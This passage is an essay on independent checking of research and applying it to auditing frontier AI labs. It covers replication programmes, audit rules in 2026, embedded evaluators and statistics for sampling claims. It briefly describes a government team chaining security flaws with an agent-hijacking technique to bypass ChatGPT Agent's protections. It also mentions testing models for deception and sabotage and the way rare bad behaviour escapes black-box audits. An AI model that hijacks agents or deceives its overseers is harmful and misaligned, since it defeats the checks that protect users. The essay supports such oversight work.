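He, Qian and Strahan (2010), in *Credit Ratings and the Evolution of the Mortgage-Backed Securities Market*, compared deals by large and small issuers from 2000 to 2006. A greater share of the large issuers' deals got AAA ratings. When the market fell, the prices of their bonds fell further in both the AAA and the lower tranches, mainly among bonds from 2004 to 2006. Without these larger falls, the higher ratings might have meant only that large issuers sold safer mortgages.

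Investors seem to have had some doubts about the ratings even before the crash. A companion paper, *Are All Ratings Created Equal?*, found that large issuers' bonds from 2004 to 2006 initially paid higher yields than similar bonds from small issuers. A higher yield usually means that buyers see more risk.

The agencies could have been generous to large issuers because those issuers brought them more business or because the agencies trusted well-known names. The timing supports the commercial explanation, which He and colleagues favour. Many large issuers were presumably already well known in 2000, but their business became especially valuable during the boom.

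Duflo and colleagues cite two other studies that also point to commercial pressure. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency probably had more business to lose. Griffin and Tang (2011) found that, within a single agency, the team monitoring existing ratings judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team closer to the business side. If deference to famous issuers had been the main cause, it should have affected both teams. Deference may still have contributed, because a large issuer is usually both a valuable customer and a familiar name, and none of these studies fully separates the two effects.

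### Reproducing papers in bulk

Most papers get checked only if somebody becomes suspicious or curious. Organized programmes instead choose in advance which journals and years to cover, then recruit people to check the papers. This makes prestige matter less to which papers get checked, because nobody has to doubt a paper's authors first.

The Institute for Replication recruits researchers to test recent work in economics and political science. Some do this at "replication games", one-day events where small teams of researchers in the same field each take on a paper. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur et al., 2026) covers the first 110 papers the institute tested, all from leading journals that require authors to share data and code.

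SCORE, a project funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, covered older papers and more of the social and behavioural sciences. It involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). Western University's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?* describes how they examined 600 papers from 62 prominent journals to see whether repeating the same analysis on the same data gave the same results. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports new evidence they collected on 274 claims from 164 papers.

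| Programme | Papers published | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Replication | 2022–23 | Same data and code | 85% reproduced |
| Institute for Replication | 2022–23 | Other reasonable analyses of the same data | 72% of significant estimates stayed significant, in the same direction |
| SCORE | 2009–18 | Same data and analysis | About half reproduced exactly, three-quarters at least approximately |
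| SCORE | 2009–18 | New evidence for the same claim | 49% of papers replicated |

The other 28 percent of estimates were not necessarily wrong. Many published results only just pass the test for statistical significance, so even a harmless change in method can make them fail. The typical estimate in the institute's reanalyses was 99 percent of its original size.

The drop was much larger when SCORE collected new evidence. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Some decline was likely even if the original researchers had made no mistakes, because SCORE chose only positive results, which are more likely to be overestimates. The proportion of results that replicated ranged from 29 to 75 percent, depending on which of 13 definitions of success the researchers used.

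Rerunning the authors' code misses some errors, because faulty code usually reproduces the same wrong result. Reopening Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet, for example, would only have given their published figure again. The institute's teams also read the code, and found errors in about a quarter of the papers, including serious ones such as large numbers of duplicated observations or a mislabelled main variable. The true share is probably higher, since many authors hadn't supplied their raw data.

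Journals can make this work easier. Among the journals the institute covers, the share of papers with data and code attached rose from 59 percent in 2014 to about 90 percent in 2021–23. Where a journal appointed a data editor to enforce its rules, much of the improvement came within a year. Unlike the simulation of data-sharing policies, this evidence comes from journals that changed their practices, but it doesn't show that critics found errors sooner.

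The Center for Open Science also reports that SCORE reproduced results more often when they came from journals that required data sharing. Those journals may have attracted more careful authors, so the rule may not explain the whole difference.

The programmes check prestigious journals much more than obscure ones. The institute gave its teams shortlists of about five papers from those journals in their field. About 45 percent of teams said they chose a paper for its methods, 36 percent for its journal and about 25 percent for the time the work would take. Fewer than 4 percent said they chose one because they doubted its main results. Neither programme's results show whether papers by famous authors were more likely to be picked than others in the same journal.

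The institute also seems to have made authors more willing to respond to criticism. It checks each report's tone, sends the report to the authors before publication and releases their response alongside it. About 95 percent of the authors it contacted replied, and some disagreement remained in only 23 percent of cases. Andrew King, by contrast, got no reply to his emails about the sustainability paper. Authors have more reason to reply when they know an institute will publish its report anyway than when they can hope a lone critic will give up. But the authors the institute contacted had already shared their data, so they may have been unusually cooperative to begin with.

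### Whether a famous name predicts a sound result

The institute asked six teams of analysts to examine independently whether papers by prestigious authors held up more often, using its results for the 110 papers. Such a pattern would give readers a good reason to check those authors' papers less. Each team chose its own measure of prestige, based on institutions, and compared the original authors with the people who had checked their work. The overall conclusion was that authors' characteristics didn't predict how well the results held up.

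This null result may mean that prestige was unrelated to quality, or that prestigious authors did worse work and deferential checkers treated it more gently. The second explanation seems less likely, because the checkers had the data and code and knew that the authors would see their reports, but the analysts can't rule it out. With 110 papers, a correlation must be at least about 0.19 to be statistically significant, so the analysts could also have missed a weak relationship. And all the papers had already passed review at leading journals, so the sample excludes many of the differences that prestige might predict in research as a whole.

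*A discipline-wide investigation of the replicability of Psychology papers over the past two decades* (Youyou, Yang and Uzzi, 2023) used a machine-learning model to estimate, from the text of more than 14,000 papers, each paper's chance of replication. Papers whose authors had more publications and citations scored higher, but the prestige of the authors' universities made no difference. These scores are predictions, and the researchers didn't repeat most of the experiments.

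Nobody has found an easy way to tell which papers will replicate. The New York Times (2026) reports that AI predictions of SCORE's results were better than chance but far from perfect, and that experts couldn't rely on their instincts either. If an author's reputation were a very strong clue, the results should have been easier to predict. Readers therefore have little reason to skip checking a paper just because its authors work at a famous university, at least for papers in good journals.

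The checkers' own experience mattered more than the authors' standing. Teams that were better at coding found that fewer results held up. They don't seem to have chosen weaker papers, since more experienced teams were less likely to choose a paper out of doubt about it. A programme that has beginners check difficult work could therefore pass work that should fail, even if the beginners aren't impressed by the authors.

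### Reviewing the plan before the results

In a Registered Report, researchers submit their question and methods to a journal before they collect data. If reviewers approve the plan, the journal commits to publishing the paper whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44 percent of the Registered Reports and 96 percent of the ordinary papers. Authors chose the format themselves and may have saved Registered Reports for riskier ideas. Still, the gap is so large that ordinary journals are probably leaving out many negative results, or authors are finding ways to turn them into positive ones.

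Authors volunteer for this format, so nobody selects prestigious work for it. It also removes only part of a famous name's advantage. Reviewers can't be impressed by results that don't exist yet, but they may still approve a weak plan if they know an eminent scientist wrote it. A journal could hide the names at that stage, though experiments on blind review suggest this would make reviewers fairer rather than better at finding faults.

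### Paying people to find errors

Software companies often pay "bug bounties" to outsiders who find security flaws. Malte Elson, a psychologist at the University of Bern, and his colleagues have adapted the idea to science in a project called ERROR. "We cannot seriously rely on coincidental discovery of errors," Elson says in Dementia Researcher's *Cash for catching scientific errors*.

*ERЯOR*, by Elson, Hussey and colleagues, describes a project that pays experts to examine highly cited papers, mostly in psychology, along with their data and code. The experts earn more for finding more serious errors. Authors who agree to take part also receive money if their work proves reliable. The sums are modest, at most a few thousand Swiss francs.

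Choosing papers by citations directs more checking towards famous work. But the ERROR project needs the authors' consent, partly because it can't examine most papers without their data, so those who most fear a check can refuse it. Elson acknowledges in *The ERROR project* that many highly cited papers will go unexamined for this reason. At the time, the project had published four of about 100 planned reviews, and one of the four had found an error affecting a core conclusion. Four reviews are far too few to estimate how common such errors are. Even if the papers had been a random sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 80 percent.

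Paying experts more for finding serious errors also doesn't fully prevent deference, because an expert who trusts the author will expect to earn little from checking. Gujarat's bonuses avoided this problem because auditors earned them for matching a second measurement, whether the plant was clean or dirty. Science rarely has a second measurement, but a programme could plant known errors in some papers and pay experts partly for how many they catch.

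*Detecting errors, fabrication, and misconduct in clinical trials* (Jané and Mvududu, 2026) describes a newer project, Audit Clinical Evidence, which checks published medical trials. The project's website counts 139 violations of research integrity in its first two audits. The audited trials had citations in 514 articles, 94 systematic reviews and 26 clinical guidelines. It is hard to tell from the count of violations how many would change a trial's conclusions. The citations are a better argument for auditing such trials, because an error in a widely cited trial can affect the treatment of many patients before anyone looks for it.

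### Comparing the designs

None of these studies measured whether a design reduced the time it took to discover errors, so the table rates only the evidence that each design improves checking or makes reports more honest.

| Design | Stage it acts on | Strength of evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly assigned auditors with central pay, repeat visits and accuracy bonuses | Judging the evidence; testing in use | Strong for the package (a randomized trial at 473 plants), weak for each part | About $1,300 per plant |
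| Required data and code, enforced by a data editor | Rerunning | Moderate for making files available, weak for finding errors sooner | An editor's time and extra work for authors |
| Organized reproduction of recent papers | Deciding to check; rerunning; acceptance | Moderate (errors in about a quarter of 110 papers, but no comparison group) | An average of 13 working days per paper, largely by volunteers |
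| Replication with new evidence | Deciding to check; rerunning | Moderate (164 papers, with results that depend on the definition of success) | High, since each claim needs new evidence |
| Registered Reports | Judging the evidence | Moderate for reducing the excess of positive results, none on prestige | An extra round of review before the research starts |
| Payment for finding errors | Deciding to check; rerunning | Weak (four published reviews in Elson's account) | Up to a few thousand Swiss francs per paper |

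## Applying these designs to frontier AI labs

In the Gujarat trial, plants no longer chose or paid their auditors. Frontier AI labs are now bringing in outside auditors too, but they mostly choose the auditors themselves and decide what to show them.

### The rules in December 2026

In September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes its main terms. Each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, and "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to test whether the monitoring works. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports.

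The accord gave no dates, but the White House published some on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027. The commitments are voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish. A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract, before the auditor has seen any records.

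Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could judge controls it helped design, or could agree to leave out the biggest risks. Desai's firm sells this kind of assessment, so stricter rules might bring it business, but anyone can confirm the gap by reading the accord's clause on auditors. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), also by a professional auditor, warns that careful auditors need protection from careless ones who undercut them, which was also a problem in Gujarat's old system.

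Companies can sign the European Union's 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, though Meta declined to. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models before release. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they look for an evaluator and can't find one. The code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of an adequate search.

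After release, signatories must also give some independent testers free access, including to versions with fewer safeguards. They may not retaliate against testers who follow certain rules, and they normally can't delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days. This limits correction delay more directly than anything in the White House accord.

California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model. It doesn't require developers to use outside evaluators. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly outside audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows SB 53.

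| | Who picks the tester | Who pays | Access | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The company | No rule in the audit clause | No rule in the audit clause | No rule in the audit clause; the tester reports to a board committee |
| EU code | The company | No general rule, but some testers get free access | Enough for a proper test, and in some cases versions with fewer safeguards | The tester, subject to confidentiality |
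| SB 53 and RAISE Act | The company, if it uses one | No rule | No rule | The company must disclose outside testers' involvement |

None of these rules takes the choice of auditor away from the company.

### What outside testers can see and publish

Government testers don't need a lab's money, but they need its cooperation to test an unreleased model. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have worked with labs under voluntary agreements. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House reviewed a framework under which companies can submit models for government testing up to 30 days before release.

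In 2025, CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. OpenAI described the episode that September in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems*. CAISI found two security flaws, which OpenAI at first thought were useless to attackers because other protections would stop them. CAISI then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent and got past those protections in about half of its attempts. This working attack was much harder to dismiss than an argument that one might be possible, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

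Private testers have traditionally examined models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face intrusion, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, wants evaluators to work inside labs with the same access as employees.

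In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise. Anthropic announced in October that a METR team had started work (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire in November. The table compares three of the arrangements.

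| Tester and lab | People and time | Access | Limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Company laptops, offices and internal tools, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk team | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in categories set in advance |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
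| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models and their raw reasoning, selected tests and past records | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on models used only inside OpenAI |

The details of METR's access come from a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). The redaction categories include customers' data, legally privileged material and information about the design of Anthropic's models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

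OpenAI's arrangements are narrower than Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls them much more restrictive, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask to see more, but OpenAI decides whether to allow it. OpenAI also approves the staff Transluce sends.

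Apollo also can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week. If OpenAI won't confirm this and Apollo can't find the records, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and explain how that limits its conclusions. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reports concern that the limits on access could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

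Still, the right to describe these limits is valuable because without it, readers can't tell whether an evaluator looked for a problem and found none or never had the chance to look. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right an essential part of the agreement.

METR used a similar right in November, when its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The evaluators could freely publish their main conclusions about risk, and they described what kinds of evidence were missing. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. For this assessment, it could redact any non-public information, a wider power than it had described in October.

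Readers of that assessment can't check most of the evidence, so they have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. This may be an improvement, because METR has less to gain from a favourable conclusion and had already criticized Anthropic's reasoning about sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

### Deeper access and protection for critics

A clean audit means little unless readers know how much the auditor could see. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit founded by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, proposed four "AI Assurance Levels". An audit at the lowest level examines particular systems for a limited time with limited access. Higher levels give auditors more information about the company as a whole. At the top level, auditors would verify the company's conduct continuously, using methods meant to work even if the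 company tried to deceive them. AVERI suggested the first level as a baseline for the industry and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

Labels like these could stop a company from presenting a six-week look at selected documents as equal to a full inspection. They could also mislead if an auditor awarded a level for access the company promised but never gave. The auditor would need to report what access it requested and what it received, as Transluce plans to.

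In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) explain how deeper access helps auditors. A black-box auditor can only send a model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access lets the auditor examine the model's internal calculations and retrain a copy, which can reveal abilities or behaviour that ordinary questions don't bring out. Auditors can also benefit from "outside-the-box" information, such as the training data, code and results of the lab's own tests.

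Suppose a model behaves badly in response to one prompt in 100,000. An auditor who tries 10,000 random prompts has only about a 10 percent chance of seeing the bad behavior. Someone who can inspect the model's internals or training data may be able to narrow down which prompts to try. Deeper access raises d, the chance that a check finds an existing fault, but doesn't by itself make anyone more willing to look or to publish.

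Many people who find faults in AI models have no agreement with the lab. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, argues that these people need a reporting system like the one that exists for software security. It proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, legal protection for researchers who follow agreed rules, and a centre that passes reports to every company affected. The centre matters because a trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's.

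Legal protection would reduce a critic's expected losses from going public, and requiring the lab to respond could raise the chance that the criticism succeeds. But legal protection wouldn't help someone who fears losing a friend or a future job at the lab, and it can't give outsiders access to a model that only the lab's employees use.

### Choosing claims at random

Choosing at random which results an auditor reruns prevents the lab from leaving out doubtful ones and the auditor from skipping those that look safe, as a famous lab's results tend to.

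Suppose a system card contains 40 claims that someone could rerun, and 4 of them are wrong. If an auditor picks n claims at random, the chance that all four wrong ones escape is

(40 − n)(39 − n)(38 − n)(37 − n) / (40 · 39 · 38 · 37).

With ten claims, the auditor has about a 70 percent chance of picking at least one wrong claim. The table also gives results for when a rerun exposes a wrong claim only half the time, and for when the system card has just one wrong claim, which a rerun always exposes.

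| Claims rerun | Finds at least one of 4 wrong claims | Same, if reruns expose half of faults | Finds the only wrong claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 43% | 23% | 13% |
| 10 | 70% | 42% | 25% |
| 20 | 95% | 69% | 50% |

An auditor who reruns five claims will probably miss the problem, while one who reruns twenty reliably will almost certainly find it. Increasing the number of claims from ten to twenty helps about as much as making ten unreliable reruns reliable, so an auditor with a fixed budget shouldn't simply run as many cheap checks as possible.

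Even if ten randomly chosen claims all hold up, the system card could still contain several wrong ones. If nine of its 40 claims were wrong, ten reruns would miss all nine about 5 percent of the time.

Some claims matter much more than others. Suppose a decision to release the model depends on eight of the 40 claims, and one of those eight is wrong. An auditor who reruns ten claims at random has a 25 percent chance of including it. An auditor who reruns all eight and two others at random is sure to include it, but has an 18 percent chance of picking at least one of the other three wrong claims. This seems a good trade when the eight concern serious dangers and the rest are scores on ordinary benchmarks.

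The lab has to fix its list of claims before any are drawn for checking, or it could drop the ones that are drawn. Even then, the lab decides what goes on the list. Random checks of that list can't reveal that the lab ran a worrying test and left it out of the system card, so the auditor also needs a record of every test the lab ran.

Random sampling is also bad at finding rare events. Suppose an auditor had read a random 5,000 of the 141,006 test runs in Anthropic's first review. If each of the three incidents involved a single run, the auditor would have had about a 10 percent chance of finding at least one of them. An auditor looking for such incidents needs software that searches all the records, and can then read random samples to estimate how many the software misses.

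### Hiding questions, names and expected answers

A sealed test set contains questions that the developer has never seen. This prevents a lab from training on the answers, deliberately or by accident, so nobody has to rely on a verbal promise like the one OpenAI made about FrontierMath. But most frontier models run on their makers' computers, so the lab could keep a copy of the questions once an outsider sends them to the model. Testers therefore need new questions each time, unless a contract forbids keeping a copy or both sides use a secure system that neither fully controls.

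New questions are expensive to write, so sealed tests tend to be small. A model that can answer 70 percent of such questions will typically score within about 5 points of that on a 100-question test, so a tester couldn't confidently distinguish it from one that can answer 75 percent. With 1,000 questions, the typical error falls to about 1.4 points. A small sealed test can therefore reveal a large exaggeration but not a slight one.

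Hiding the developer's name helps when people grade a model's answers, because they might favour a leading lab, just as reviewers favoured a Nobel laureate. It isn't needed when automatic tests check whether a program works.

Unfortunately, a model's style can reveal its maker. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell which of five well-known chatbots had written a text. It was right 97 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The differences remained even after another model rewrote or translated the text. People may be worse at this than the classifier, but someone who uses a chatbot every day probably learns to recognize some of its habits.

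AI graders can also be biased toward particular systems. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models tended to rate their own writing higher than other texts that people considered equally good. Removing the developer's name from the text would not stop a model from preferring familiar prose.

A tester can measure how well the makers' identities are hidden by asking graders to guess the maker after scoring each answer. If famous labs' answers get higher scores only from graders who guess correctly, the names may be influencing the scores. Those graders could also be more expert, so a better test would randomly attach true and false names to some of the answers.

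Knowing the lab's result can also influence testers, as Feynman thought Millikan's value had influenced later physicists. A tester who gets 10 percent where the lab reported 25 will look for a mistake in the setup, while one who gets 25 will probably stop checking.

Testers can prevent this by writing up their result before seeing the lab's figure. But they often have good reason to suspect a low score, because models can do much worse with badly written instructions or too little time. The lab could therefore give the tester its settings but not its scores. The tester would then record a result, compare it with the lab's and publish both, along with any changes made after the comparison.

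This works only if the tester hasn't already seen the lab's score, which for a released model is usually in the launch announcement. Evaluators inside a lab face a different problem, because they talk to the people who ran the tests. According to Сизов's report, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues. The team is much better informed as a result, but it is also likely to hear Anthropic's interpretation before forming its own. One solution is to give the same evidence to a second team that works off-site and doesn't talk to the lab's staff.

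### Paying testers and publishing what they find

Under pooled payment, labs would contribute to a common fund, and someone other than the labs would assign and pay the auditors. An auditor then couldn't win more work by going easy on a lab. The fund would also have to be independent of its largest contributors, and there are so few frontier labs that it would depend heavily on each one's contribution.

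A tester can depend on a lab for access as well as money. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only the cost of computing, equipment and workspace. But the two organizations plan a larger assessment in early 2027 and haven't settled the details, so Transluce will write its first report while it still needs OpenAI's agreement to the next assessment. Transluce may be perfectly willing to criticize OpenAI anyway, but it has a conflict of interest that a guarantee of access would remove and a common fund alone would not.

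Some testers have much larger commercial interests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal suggests that Goodfire's owners value their independence, but an auditor that a client might one day buy still has more at stake than its fee.

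Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. It also uses the consulting firm Accenture, which announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to bring Anthropic's models to business customers. Desai wants assessors to disclose relationships like this before they start. Readers can then allow for a conflict of interest, but they still won't know how much to allow for it.

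A duty to publish would prevent a lab from withholding an unfavourable report. It would need exceptions for details that could help someone make a weapon or attack a computer system, and those exceptions could cover most of a report, as Anthropic's redactions in November show. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants assessors to give it time to fix problems before they publish. A short delay is sensible if an attacker could exploit the problem, but without a deadline, a slow repair could keep the finding secret indefinitely.

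A public register would help with the reports that can't appear in full. It could list each assessment when it begins, with the claims the auditor plans to test and the date the report is due. If no report appeared, outsiders would at least know to ask why.

As a partial substitute, Transluce will, under its agreement, send its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, including anything it can't publish. The committee can act on a result about an internal model, but outsiders won't know if it fails to act when it should.

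### Objections

Security is the most serious objection to deep access. Someone could steal a model from an auditor's laptop, or use what is on it to learn how to defeat the model's safeguards. Labs can reduce this risk by having auditors work on site, on company machines, and Casper and colleagues suggest similar physical and legal protections. A redaction may protect the public or only the company's lead over its rivals, and it is harder to tell which. The company has an interest in the answer, so a government official with clearance to see the full report would be a better judge.

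Cost is a stronger objection for small developers than for the largest labs, which already spend enormous sums on training and testing. Desai warns that an expensive process could shut small developers out, in which case an audit might become another mark of prestige that only well-known companies can afford. Random checks could keep the price down, since a small developer wouldn't have to pay for rerunning the tests behind every claim.

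There are also few people who can do the work. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. METR now has agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and its team at Anthropic has six people. The Institute for Replication's results suggest that beginners may be a poor substitute. Labs could ease the shortage by dividing the work. Ordinary auditors can check whether a monitoring system was switched on, while specialists judge whether it would catch a deceptive model.

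The shortage also makes it hard to find evaluators with no ties to the labs. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and not independent enough, and that Anthropic could withdraw its access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some lab employees. Gyges thinks METR would fail the independence rules that apply to accountants. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that other critics object to some evaluators' links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good.

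METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic and told readers how much Anthropic redacted, which an auditor intent on pleasing its client would be unlikely to do. But a friendly auditor could criticize details and still be lenient on the main question, and outsiders couldn't tell without the redacted evidence. Excluding everyone with ties to the labs would leave very few people who understand the models. It seems more practical to bar staff from auditing close friends or recent employers, and to have a group with different funders repeat some of the work.

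### Checking the auditor

An auditor with a good reputation could itself go unchecked. Suppose that 30 of a lab's 100 safety claims are wrong, and an auditor catches half of the wrong ones without rejecting any correct ones. The auditor passes 85 claims, of which 15, or about 18 percent, are wrong. Readers who believe the auditor catches 95 percent of wrong claims will think only about 2 percent of the approved ones are wrong, and will see little reason to test those claims themselves.

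A second auditor helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it also catches half of the wrong claims, independently of the first, the share of wrong claims among those that pass both audits falls to about 10 percent. If it uses the same methods and misses the same wrong claims, the share stays at 18 percent, but readers may be more confident because two respected groups agree. Sharing a single tester carries a similar risk, as Irregular's faulty setup showed.

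One safeguard, modeled on Gujarat's repeat visits, would be to retest a random fifth of the claims an auditor had approved, without telling the auditor in advance which ones. The people retesting them would have to come from outside the auditor's usual circle, or they might defer to the auditor.

Labs could also agree to let a third party plant known faults in a test version of a model or in a set of records, which would give a direct estimate of how many faults an auditor misses. A precise estimate requires many planted faults. If an auditor finds five of ten, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19 to 81 percent. If it finds 50 of 100, the range narrows to about 40 to 60 percent, which is precise enough to show that the auditor's approval deserves less trust than its reputation suggests. Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, in which case the test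 would overstate the detection rate.
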